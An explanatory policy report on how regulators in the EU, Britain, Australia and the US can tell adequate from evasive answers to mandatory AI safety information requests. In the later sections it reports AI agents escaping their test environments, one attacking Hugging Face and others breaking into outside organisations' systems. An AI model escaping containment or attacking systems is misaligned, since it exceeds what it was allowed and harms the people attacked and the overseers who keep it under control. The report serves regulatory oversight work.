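# How regulators can tell adequate from evasive responses to mandatory AI safety information requests

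## What is a mandatory AI safety information request, and how can a full reply still say nothing?

A mandatory AI safety information request is a regulator's legally backed demand that a named company answer questions about the safety of its AI, or hand over documents, by a deadline. Laws also call it a notice, an order or a request for information (RFI). The recipient is normally a developer, the company that builds an AI model or service, which the EU's AI Act calls a "provider". AI developers have only recently begun to receive these requests. The European Commission sent its first batch under the AI Act to more than 30 companies in August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had already used a similar power on internet platforms for some years, and had found that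 X Corp left answers blank and that Google gave generic ones.

The questions use a few technical terms. A model is the computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as text or an image, and it is the core of a product like a chatbot. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the AI from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. An incident is a failure or misuse of an AI system that could cause harm.

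### Why regulators have to ask

The company that built a model holds most of the facts that bear on its safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders don't: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Companies keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for decent reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. Outsiders can't simply repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

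Anyone can use a released chatbot and see what it refuses to do, but that doesn't show how the developer tested it, how many people did the testing, or whether anybody monitors it for misuse after release. Companies do publish test results, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Public disclosure has also declined. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score AI companies on how much they disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They changed the scoring criteria and added companies between the two editions, which may explain part of the drop, but some companies did stop publishing facts that they had published the year before.

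Models that a developer uses only in-house are even harder to observe. When a product is released, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company wants them to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an in-house model produces none of this evidence, so a regulator may not even know the model exists. A regulator can usually demand information only from a company that the law covers, but it may need that information to find out whether the law covers the company.

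In the months before August 2026, the EU had no power to compel AI developers to provide information. An official told Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, that the larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the AI Act already required. Access to the models was also voluntary. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI volunteered to give the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the power to demand information the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable facts the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these developers)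 cannot judge whether a company is meeting its other duties.

### Requests, standing duties and questionnaires

People often run together three different ways in which safety information leaves a company.

An information request goes to a named company and contains questions the regulator chose. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Act lets the Commission send one to the developer of a general-purpose AI model, the EU term for a model that can do many different tasks and go into many products. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for a bad answer. eSafety can also enforce its notices with civil penalties, and can order a single report or a series.

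A standing duty applies to every company of a certain kind without anyone having to ask. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI, both impose such duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York) and send the authorities a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries are a weak point because the developer decides what goes into them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that both laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and that neither gives the regulator a way to verify them.

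No law requires companies to answer a voluntary questionnaire. The best-known one in AI safety is the survey used for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine companies. Five of the nine completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

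For certain AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Office can send what lawyers call a simple request as well as a binding one. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading reply. Oddly, this makes silence safer than a careless answer. A binding request requires a reply, so disputes shift to the quality of the answer.

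### Four qualities of an answer

An answer is **responsive** if it addresses the regulator's question rather than a related one. It is **complete** if it covers every part of that question, for the whole period and every model or service specified. It is **accurate** if it is true and does not mislead by omission. It is **informative** if it could change a competent reader's judgement of how safe the model is.

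An invented case shows how a reply can be complete but uninformative. A regulator asks a developer, "How many staff work on safety testing, and what did they test last quarter?" In fact, twelve people work full time on safety testing, down from nineteen the quarter before. Last quarter they red-teamed the company's only model by asking it for help with cyberattacks in 200 different ways, and 30 attempts got past its safeguards.

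| The developer's reply | What is wrong with it | Is the box full? |
|---|---|---|
| (blank) | There is no answer | No |
| "Eighty-five people work on user safety. Last quarter they handled 41,000 complaints and closed 600 accounts for attempted cyberattacks." | Not responsive: this is customer moderation, and the question was about testing | Yes |
| "Twelve people work full time on safety testing, down from nineteen the quarter before." | Not complete: the second half of the question has no answer | Yes |
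| "Nineteen people work full time on safety testing. Last quarter they red-teamed our safeguards against cyberattack requests, and 30 of 200 attempts got through." | Not accurate: nineteen is the old figure | Yes |
| "Twelve people work full time on safety testing. Last quarter they tested our model's safeguards." | Not informative: it is true, and almost any developer could have written the second sentence | Yes |

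Strictly speaking, the reply about complaints is also incomplete, because it covers neither half of the question the regulator asked. It looks complete only as an answer to the question the developer preferred, so it makes sense to check responsiveness first.

An official who checks only that every box has something in it will catch the blank and pass the other four replies. Checking that the box contains a number passes the same four. Their faults take different kinds of work to find. A reader can spot the moderation figures and the missing half by comparing the reply carefully with the question. Spotting the wrong headcount requires the payroll or last quarter's answer. The last reply needs a reader who knows what a description of a red-teaming exercise normally contains. Such readers are scarce. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked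 on AI safety.

Something close to the invented question exists in real life, in both a compulsory and a voluntary form. In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four makers of AI companions, which are chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners. As eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes, the notices covered July to September 2025 and asked for the number of staff in certain categories on 30 September, and about red-teaming. Two of the services, Nomi and Chub AI, turned out to have no staff dedicated to trust and safety or to moderation, and neither had red-teamed all the models it used. "None" is about as short as an answer gets, and it is more informative than most paragraphs. (Chub AI withdrew its service from Australia when eSafety began to ask about child protection.)

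The Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe their work and give an approximate number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI named two leaders and listed subteams and projects. Anthropic listed teams, with links, and Meta gave two team names and a link. None of the three gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, wrote "10+". Another question asked which elements of an emergency response the company had in place, including a full live drill in the past twelve months. OpenAI wrote at some length about response plans, on-call staff and rolling back models but didn't mention a drill. Anthropic referred the reader to three of its published documents.

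None of this proves bad faith. The companies had no obligation to answer the institute, their answers were going to be public, and a headcount can be commercially sensitive. But those boxes all contained text, and a regulator who received the same text under a binding request would still not know how many people work on safety at three of the largest AI companies. Christoph fears that the EU's new powers will lead to this outcome, with paperwork that meets a legal requirement but provides no usable safety information.

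### Evasion, error, ignorance and bad questions

An evasive reply looks like an answer but withholds something the regulator asked for and the developer knows. A poor reply that doesn't meet all of these conditions is not evasive.

The developer may have made an honest mistake, for example if someone in the legal department copied "nineteen" from last quarter's spreadsheet.

Or the developer may not know the answer. This excuse is more plausible for questions about how a model behaves than for questions about, say, the number of people on the payroll. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give solid numerical assurances that it will avoid a particular harm. They may not even know what their models have already done. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)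 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She was explaining why the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. So "we do not know how often this has happened" can be true and even informative, since a regulator would like to know that a developer has lost track.

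The fault may also lie with the regulator, if its question is ambiguous. "How many staff work on safety testing?" leaves unclear whether to count contractors, or an engineer who spends one day a week on tests. Two honest people could look at the same office and answer twelve and forty. Similarly, "last quarter" could mean the calendar quarter or the company's financial one. eSafety's notices removed much of this ambiguity by fixing a date for the headcount and a three-month reporting period, and by defining words such as "model" and "red-teaming". This gives developers less room to blame the wording when their answers miss the point.

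These cases can look identical to the regulator. A company could write "nineteen" by mistake or as a lie, and the regulator does not normally see the drafts and emails that would show which. If it had to establish intent first, it could seldom call an answer inadequate. A workable test therefore starts by identifying which of the four qualities the answer lacks and leaves motive for later. This first step treats honest and dishonest companies alike, but it is a small burden on an honest company, which only has to supply the missing fact or explain why it can't. What the company does next is also some evidence of motive. If it answers a precise follow-up with the same vague paragraph, an innocent explanation becomes harder to believe, because a developer that had made a mistake could send the right figure.

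The wording of Article 91 fits this order. It refers to fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which describes the information rather than the sender's state of mind, and it keeps the company responsible even when its lawyers supplied the answer. The last row of the table is a harder case. "They tested our model's safeguards" is correct, covers what the regulator asked, and misleads nobody, so it is not obvious that any of the three words applies.

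## Which authorities can compel AI developers to answer, and what must the answer be?

The European Union wrote its main power to request information specifically for AI developers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and eSafety in Australia can question developers under online safety laws, which apply to a chatbot only because it is an online service. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, relies on powers that cover almost any business. The wording of the laws also differs on what the answer must be, so an incomplete answer that could lead to a fine in the EU may be harder to challenge elsewhere.

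| Power | Who asks whom | About what | What the law requires of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission asks developers of general-purpose AI models | Documents the Act requires, and anything else needed to assess compliance | They "shall supply the information requested"; fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a, simple request | The AI Office asks companies behind certain AI systems | Whether the system complies | No duty to reply, but a reply must be "correct and not misleading" |
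| EU AI Act, Article 75a, request by decision | The same | The same | A reply is compulsory; fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 100 | Ofcom asks online services and others who hold relevant information | Anything Ofcom needs for its online safety work | It must follow the notice and be "accurate in all material respects" |
| Australian Online Safety Act, sections 49 and 56 | eSafety asks social media, messaging and other online services | How far the service met the government's online safety expectations | The company must comply "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so" |
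| US FTC Act, section 6(b) | The FTC asks most businesses | Their organisation, conduct, practices and management | "Reports or answers in writing to specific questions", on oath if the FTC wishes |
| US FTC Act, section 20 | The FTC asks anyone who may have information about a suspected violation | The suspected violation | Answers given "separately and fully in writing under oath" |

### What the Commission can ask about a model

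Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act already requires a developer to have. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists these as the technical documentation, the information for businesses that build on the model, the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, have extra duties on evaluation, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity, and the Commission can request the related records too.

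The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Most of the harder questions will be requests of this kind, because a developer writes its standing documents before the Commission has a particular worry about its model.

Developers can contest a request by arguing that the information isn't "necessary". Suppose the Commission asks how many people test a model's safeguards. For a model with systemic risk, the number bears on whether the developer is meeting its duty to assess and reduce that risk. The developer of a less capable model has no such duty, and could object that its headcount wouldn't help the Commission assess compliance with anything. Article 78 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary"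 for assessing risk and using their powers. Since every request has to state its purpose, a developer can check each question against that purpose.

The European Commission doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing to request information. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so a request may be a routine check. A request may also follow a complaint from a business that has built a product on the model, and Mondaq expects such complaints to become more important.

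Under Article 91, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request for information. The dialogue is optional, so a developer can't refuse to answer because there wasn't one. Officials also hold less formal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available where talking is not sufficient. Under Article 91, the duty to supply information arises from the request, not the dialogue before it. Still, a conversation can make the later answer easier to judge. If a developer has explained that it counts contractors separately from employees, officials can word the question to match, and the developer will struggle to claim afterwards that it didn't understand.

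Two other groups can get information from developers through the Commission. One is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must give reasons for its request, and the AI Office then decides whether to send one to the developer, according to SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. The information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks, which include warning of systemic risks and helping to develop methods for testing models. These tasks give the panel broader grounds, in one respect, than the Commission has for its own requests. The panel could seek the results of a failed safety test to design a better one, even if nobody doubts that the developer obeyed the law.

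(Article 91 contains a small drafting slip here. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph is about how the Commission chooses the experts, and the tasks are in the next one. SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* has the right reference.)

The other group is the national authorities that supervise AI products. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75(3) lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then, within 30 days, pass on any information it considers relevant. A developer's answer may therefore be read by an official who has never dealt with the developer and is investigating another company's product.

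### What Article 91 demands of the answer

The developer or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and anyone who answers for a company must have authority to represent it. The article requires complete and accurate answers only indirectly, through the warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently".

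Article 91 also doesn't require an answer to be understandable. Under the July 2026 procedural rules, a developer's written observations in response to the Commission's preliminary findings must be "correct, complete and not misleading", and also "clear, well-structured and intelligible". They normally can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The same rules set no such standard or page limit for answers to information requests. A developer could send 4,000 pages of test logs in which the requested figure appears only once. The Commission might call that misleading, or argue that the developer has not really supplied anything, but it would have to rely on general wording to do so.

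The European Commission's rules are stricter about the form of a response than its content. Documents must be sent digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which meets the EU's highest standard of proof. If a document or part of it is unusable, contains malware, or has a signature that officials can't verify, it legally counts as not received, and the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix it. A document that meets these requirements counts as delivered even if it contains only marketing material. A developer can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

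Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have a grace period until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Article 91 does not exempt these models from questions. But it ties additional questions to the assessment of compliance, and a developer could argue that there is nothing to assess until its duties apply. The Commission could fairly reply that it may need some facts, starting with the release date, to determine whether the grace period covers the model. The developer's argument will mostly cease to apply in August 2027, and it will matter less in practice before then as companies replace their older models.

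### Is a "simple request" under Article 91 optional?

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, adds that the request was not as simple as the heading suggests. He is right, and the request's length is not the only reason.

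In EU law, a "simple request" is an information request that a company may lawfully ignore. In competition cases, a 2003 regulation lets the Commission choose between a simple request and a binding decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes the same distinction. A lawyer who knows those laws could read the August heading and conclude that the client did not have to answer the letter.

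The text of the AI Act, however, strongly suggests that developers must answer a request made under Article 91. That article describes only one kind of request and says the developer shall supply the information. Article 101 then makes it a separate offence to have "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, which would be pointless if developers could ignore one. In July 2026 the EU's legislators added a choice between simple requests and decisions to the Act, but they put it in Article 75a, which concerns AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires every simple request under that article to state that "there is no obligation to provide the information requested". The current version of Article 91 has no equivalent sentence.

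There is some support for the view that an Article 91 request is a lesser act than a decision, and that the Commission would have to do something more formal before anyone had to obey. When the AI Office makes a request by decision under Article 75a, it must mention the company's right to have the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, review that decision. Article 91 requires no such mention. The procedural rules likewise use the word "decision" when the Commission demands access to a model, but only "requests" when it wants documents or information.

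This argument is stronger evidence that the drafters left a gap over court review than that the duty is voluntary. It doesn't adequately explain the fine in Article 101, and Mondaq calls the requests formal and legally binding. The better reading is that a developer must answer an Article 91 request whatever its heading, and that the heading came from the vocabulary of other EU laws. If the letters had told developers that they need not reply, a fine for silence would be hard to defend, because the company would have relied on what the Commission told it. Until the Court of Justice rules on a refusal, the Commission could avoid the problem by changing the heading.

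### Chatbots and other AI systems in the EU

The AI Act treats a model separately from the system built around it, such as a chatbot. When one company makes both, the Commission can ask about the model under Article 91 and about the system under Article 75a.

Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, certain systems used by banks, police forces and border agencies, and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts.

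The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision, and the choice changes the standard for a partial answer, at least on paper. The warning in a simple request mentions fines for "incorrect or misleading" information, and the warning in a decision adds "incomplete". A developer that receives a simple request with ten questions about its chatbot might answer only four, truthfully. Punishing it for the partial answer seems odd if it could lawfully have answered none.

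However, the amendments also contain Article 75c, which Osborne Clarke reproduce. It makes it punishable to supply incomplete information "in reply to a request", without distinguishing between the two types of request. Read literally, this would let the AI Office fine the developer for its four good answers. A court would more likely follow the specific wording of Article 75a, because that is what officials must tell the company before it replies. A careful developer can avoid the risk by stating plainly that it is answering questions one to four and declining the rest, so that nobody could mistake the partial reply for a full one.

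The powers over systems go further than those in Article 91 in some ways. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep documents that might be needed later. During an inspection it can ask staff for oral explanations and record their answers. For high-risk systems it can obtain the training and testing data. It can also see the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that other checks are exhausted or insufficient. The high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027, so the powers over data and source code have little use yet.

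Article 91 does not give the Commission an equivalent right to question a model developer's staff. If a developer's written answer about a model is vague, officials must either send another request or use a separate power to evaluate the model themselves.

### Britain: accurate in all material respects

Section 100 of Britain's *Online Safety Act* lets Ofcom require the companies it covers to provide any information Ofcom needs to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. Ofcom can also make a company obtain or generate information. This matters in AI because a developer can often say truthfully that it has never measured something, and Ofcom can then order the measurement. A separate power in section 101 covers information about a child's use of a service when a coroner is investigating the child's death.

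Section 102 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) sets out what the notice must contain. Like the Commission, Ofcom must describe the information, explain why it wants it and warn of the consequences of not complying. It must also specify the form of the answer. This helps prevent generic answers because Ofcom can ask for a table with one row per model and one column per test, and a page of prose then fails to follow the notice even if every sentence is true. Ofcom can also require the information at regular intervals.

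The recipient must act in accordance with the notice and ensure that the information is "accurate in all material respects". The words "incomplete" and "misleading" don't appear in the section. A missing answer breaches the duty to follow the notice. It is less clear whether a true but slanted answer is a breach, and Ofcom would have to show that the slant makes the information materially inaccurate. The word "material" helps the company when an error is small, such as reporting 41,000 complaints when the real number is 41,012.

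When a company hands over a document, Ofcom can require the company, or any of its current or former officers, to explain it. A former safety executive could therefore have to explain a policy the company no longer follows. Under section 103, Ofcom can also require a company that provides a regulated service to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that the company complies with the notice.

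The main weakness is scope, because the Act regulates only services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's open letter of November 2024, a chatbot is covered if, for example, users can share its output or their own custom characters with other people on the service, or if it searches several websites or databases. Tools that generate pornography are also covered. A chatbot that only holds private conversations and doesn't search the web may not be covered, however many people use it. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap.

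Even under the original Act, Ofcom can question companies that the safety duties do not cover. Section 100 applies to people who appear to have relevant information, as well as to regulated services. Ofcom could ask a company that supplies a model to a social network how it tested that model, even though the safety duties fall on the social network. The questions would still have to serve Ofcom's work on online safety, so they probably could not be about whether the model helps people design a biological weapon in a private chat.

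### Australia: as far as the company is capable

eSafety's power begins with a set of government expectations about how online services should protect their users. The expectations are not directly enforceable, but the duty to report on them is. Under section 49 of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*, eSafety can require a series of reports on how far a service has met the expectations, and under section 56 it can require a single report. It can specify the manner and form of the report, which is how it can put detailed questions to companies such as the makers of AI companions.

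Section 57 requires a person who receives a section 56 notice to comply "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". Whether a reply complies therefore depends on what the company was able to report as well as on what the reply says. A developer that has never counted its red-teaming exercises may be incapable of reporting how many it ran in July, but one with the figure in a database must report it, even if doing so is inconvenient or embarrassing. This standard is hard to apply because eSafety has to judge what a company could have reported without seeing its database.

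The section doesn't mention accuracy. Australia deals with false answers mainly through its general criminal law, which makes it an offence to knowingly give a Commonwealth body false information, or to knowingly omit something without which the information is misleading. That offence would be hard to prove for an ordinary vague paragraph. As in Britain, the questions concern online safety, so they cover a developer's work on weapons risks, for example, only where it bears on the government's expectations.

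### The United States: general powers for a new industry

A US executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial capacity, to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal officials have since had to use powers that legislators wrote for business in general.

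One of the FTC's two relevant powers comes from Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry by ordering companies to answer questions, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to users, particularly children, before and after release. It also asked how they develop and approve characters, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

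6(b) orders are a good way for the FTC to learn about an industry, but the public can wait years for the findings. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024. A study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers was faster, running from January 2024 to January 2025. The law restricts the publication of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so readers of a finished report may still be unable to tell which companies gave the FTC useful answers and which sent boilerplate.

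The FTC can also issue a civil investigative demand when it suspects a violation. Section 20, which governs these demands, has the strictest wording in the table. The company must answer each question separately and fully, under oath, and someone must certify that it has submitted all the required information in its possession, custody, control or knowledge. Because the answers must be separate, a company cannot respond to several questions with one general statement about its commitment to safety. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2023 that the FTC had sent OpenAI such a demand, with detailed questions about false statements its products had made about real people.

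State attorneys general have similar powers under consumer protection laws. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as sources of mental health support. Because these demands concern possible deception, they are better suited to finding out what a company told its customers than how a model behaves in a laboratory.

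California's SB 53 requires developers to file extensive material but creates no comparable power to ask them follow-up questions. Developers must send summaries of risk from internal models to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 does not oblige a developer to expand on a thin summary, so the attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to use the general investigative powers of California's state departments, which include subpoenas and written questions.

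New York's legislature initially went further. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have required a developer to show the attorney general its safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. An official could then at least have compared the published protocol with the one the company's staff use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

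Under a Texas AI act that took effect in January 2026, the attorney general can respond to a complaint about an AI system by demanding information on its purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, as well as any metrics the company uses to evaluate it. For several of these items, the act requires only a "high-level description", so a developer that replies with two paragraphs about its safeguards has arguably complied. The attorney general can also demand other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation, but has to know which ones to ask for.

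## What did the first EU requests to AI developers ask, and what came back?

The European Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act in late August 2026. It sent questions on safety and security to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty companies. All of them replied, according to Virkkunen. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. By early December it had not announced that any reply was inadequate. Outsiders know the questions mainly from officials' remarks, lawyers' summaries and news reports, which conflict in places.

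### What the Commission knew before August

Voluntary disclosure had already gone badly. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described the published accounts of training data as vague where the law called for detail. The official who complained to Bertuzzi in March that larger developers were hesitant also said that some smaller ones had been forthcoming. So the paperwork can't have been too much to complete, although a large developer may have more to lose in court from describing its data.

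Boursorama reports that in mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment, went onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to ECO, more than 700 agents were involved. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission.

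When the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, it already had the developers' own accounts of the two best-known cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and then sent formal requests. This is the only reported judgement of insufficiency. It concerns documents that the companies had no duty under Article 91 to supply, so it doesn't show that either company answered a binding request inadequately.

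### The August questions

The safety requests covered model security, evaluation by independent outsiders, and monitoring of how people use the models after release. Mondaq explains that the Commission used "security" to mean protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, which covers both theft of a model and a model escaping on its own. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

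The Commission also sent guidance with these requests on how an external evaluation should be done, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. This was sensible because a developer can claim to work with leading outside experts, and an official without a standard has little basis for checking that claim. With the guidance, the official can compare the response point by point and mark what the developer left out.

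Virkkunen told ECO that developers of very capable models are obliged to use outside testers, but the original text of Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk, requires evaluation and adversarial testing without stating that outsiders must do it. The requirement to use outsiders appears in the EU's code of practice, and Mätzler notes that a developer may comply in some way other than signing the code. A developer that says it uses no external evaluators and explains what it does instead could therefore be giving an adequate answer, even if the Commission dislikes it.

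The copyright requests were simpler. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks. The Commission asked them how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide the summary. It had published a template for the summary in July 2025, so an official can see fairly quickly whether one has arrived and which parts lack detail. Some recipients may have had a good reason for not having a summary, if the grace period still covered their models.

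Mätzler describes the structure a little differently. He says the developers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on Article 55, which sounds more like a common questionnaire with an extra part for some recipients than two separate mailings. He also infers from the requests that the AI Office expected developers to have already checked whether the rules on systemic risk apply to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. A company that replied that it was still working on these things would have answered honestly but also admitted a problem.

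### When did the requests go out, and to how many companies?

Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is much better supported, because Borak reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen also said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Mondaq probably mistook the date of the announcement for the date the requests were sent.

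The reported figures fit together best if "more than 30" is the total number of companies for the safety and copyright requests combined. A Commission spokesman gave the figure of more than 30, and in October Virkkunen gave about 10 for safety and about 20 for copyright. Those two figures are rounded, so they are compatible with a true total of, say, 33. Boursorama's account, based on what the Commission told the press on 1 September, also gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright group alone, which would bring the total to over 40 unless the groups overlapped.

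According to AWP, the Commission at first would not name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Without a full list, outsiders cannot tell whether an unnamed developer that has said nothing publicly received questions.

### What came back

On 9 November, during a visit to Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Commission had received replies from all the companies and was analysing them, but she gave no details of how much the replies disclosed. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* has the fullest version of her remarks. The Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey had a lower response rate, so the threat of a fine evidently helps to get replies.

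She also said that on Friday 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to account for "all instances in which models breached containment", say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

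The scientific panel contributed some of these questions. It had held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and Bot Mutiny relays the experts' concern that many incidents may go unreported. Asking about "all instances" would be an obvious way to address that concern.

The dates conflict here too. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter said the Commission approached the two firms in October, and Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent them requests about the incidents. The August requests may explain part of this, since they went to both companies and already touched on containment. In her Dublin speech on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which are the August topics. The Commission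 may also have made an approach in October that she didn't mention in Lisbon. The firmest date is 6 November, because she gave it on the record three days later.

### Good answers, no overall picture

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had replied and had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires. But she complained that the Commission still had no complete picture of what had happened and had learned of some cases from the press.

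This can happen even when every answer is responsive, complete and accurate. A developer might send the Commission three accurate, detailed incident reports and answer the August question about containment by correctly describing how it builds its sandboxes (closed environments for testing). An official couldn't tell from these documents whether the developer's models had escaped three times or thirty. Nor could the official tell whether one faulty setting caused all three reported escapes, because each report covers a single event and the containment answer covers only the sandbox design. The developer's answer on monitoring wouldn't help, because it covers models already on the market and these escapes happened during testing.

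The file lacks a statement that there were no other incidents. An incident report commits the developer to the truth of its account of one incident. A list of all instances also commits it to there being no others, so if a journalist finds another escape the following month, the list was incomplete and the company may face a fine under Article 101. Without such a list, leaving out that escape might have breached the duty to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have made the answer about sandbox design untrue.

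Even a request for "all instances" of a containment breach leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic explained in September that its models had reached real systems because a misconfiguration had connected their test to the internet. A company that reads the request narrowly could in good faith omit such a case, on the grounds that there was no containment to breach. The additional questions about effects in the EU and changes in practice would not reveal the omission, because they cover only the incidents the company chooses to list.

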